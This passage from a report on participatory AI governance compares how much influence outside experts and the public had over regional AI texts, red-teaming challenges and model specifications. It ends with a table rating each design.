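Local researchers don't always get priority in the drafting of regional texts, either. The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in February 2024. Reuters had reported the previous October that officials were sending a confidential draft to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. Latin American researchers wrote their own text, the Montevideo Declaration on AI and its impact in Latin America, which participants launched at Khipu, a regional machine learning meeting, in March 2023. They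 had full control of the wording, but no government was required to take the declaration to a summit.

### When participation is extractive or decorative

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels data or finds faults is working, and should at least get credit and pay. Consultation is usually short, and the organiser decides what to do with the answers. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which participants hold some power.

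Abeba Birhane and colleagues made a related argument in *Power to the People?* (2022), which Adan and colleagues summarize as finding that formal inclusion does not bring real power over how people design, deploy or evaluate AI. One of the paper's positive examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected recordings of Māori speech from its community and kept control of them when outside companies wanted the data.

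A study of pregnancy scans is a clear example of the extractive pattern. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied images from 120 patients to a team in Barcelona, which was testing whether its model worked in poorer settings. Ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. The team used a single ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware doesn't explain the division of work. The African hospitals may still benefit, because the model worked well on their patients' scans after the team adapted it.

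The organisers of the Singapore challenge have a reasonable defence. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a developer's own testers tend to look for harms the developer has already thought of, and that general lists of risks fit few places well. Bringing in outsiders helps with both problems, and the caste test supports their argument. IMDA also named the experts in its report, acknowledged that about six people can't represent a whole country, and encouraged others to reuse its method. This defence is stronger for 2024, when the experts helped choose the subject, than for 2026.

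Publishing a test and its tools does more for participants than inviting them to another consultation, if the measure is what they could still do after the organiser lost interest. Indian researchers could run a caste test with IMDA's published instructions. Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili test if it could get the computers, but the test's ten fraud tasks may depend on Singapore's platform. The people who ranked answers for OpenAI have no way to reopen the Model Spec for changes.

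The table shows where each design falls on the ladder from attending to deciding. "Drafting" includes writing part of a test. The last column gives an assessment of the evidence that participants changed something.

| Design | Who took part | Highest level reached | Who had the final say | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore challenge, 2024 | Experts from nine Asian countries | Drafting | IMDA and Humane Intelligence | Strong for the test (caste), none for a model |
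| Singapore challenge, 2026 | Experts from 14 Asian countries | Commenting | IMDA | Weak |
| Joint multilingual test, 2025 | Testing institutes, including Kenya's | Drafting | Mainly Singapore | Moderate: a new label, proposer unknown |
| Joint test of AI agents, 2025 | Testing institutes, including Kenya's | Drafting | Singapore and Britain | Strong for the test (ten tasks), none for a model |
| Global Dialogues | Public in more than 60 countries | Commenting | Whoever uses the results | Weak |
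| Anthropic's public principles, 2023 | American public | Drafting | Anthropic | Strong, but only for Americans |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | Public in 19 countries | Commenting | OpenAI | Moderate: the company's own account |
| Stanford and Meta's deliberative polls | Public in nine countries | Commenting | Meta | Weak for rules, strong as a measure of opinion |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | African governments and experts | Deciding, for governments | The Union's Executive Council | Strong in Africa, weak elsewhere |
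| Montevideo Declaration, 2023 | Latin American researchers | Deciding, for their own text | The researchers | Weak outside the text itself |
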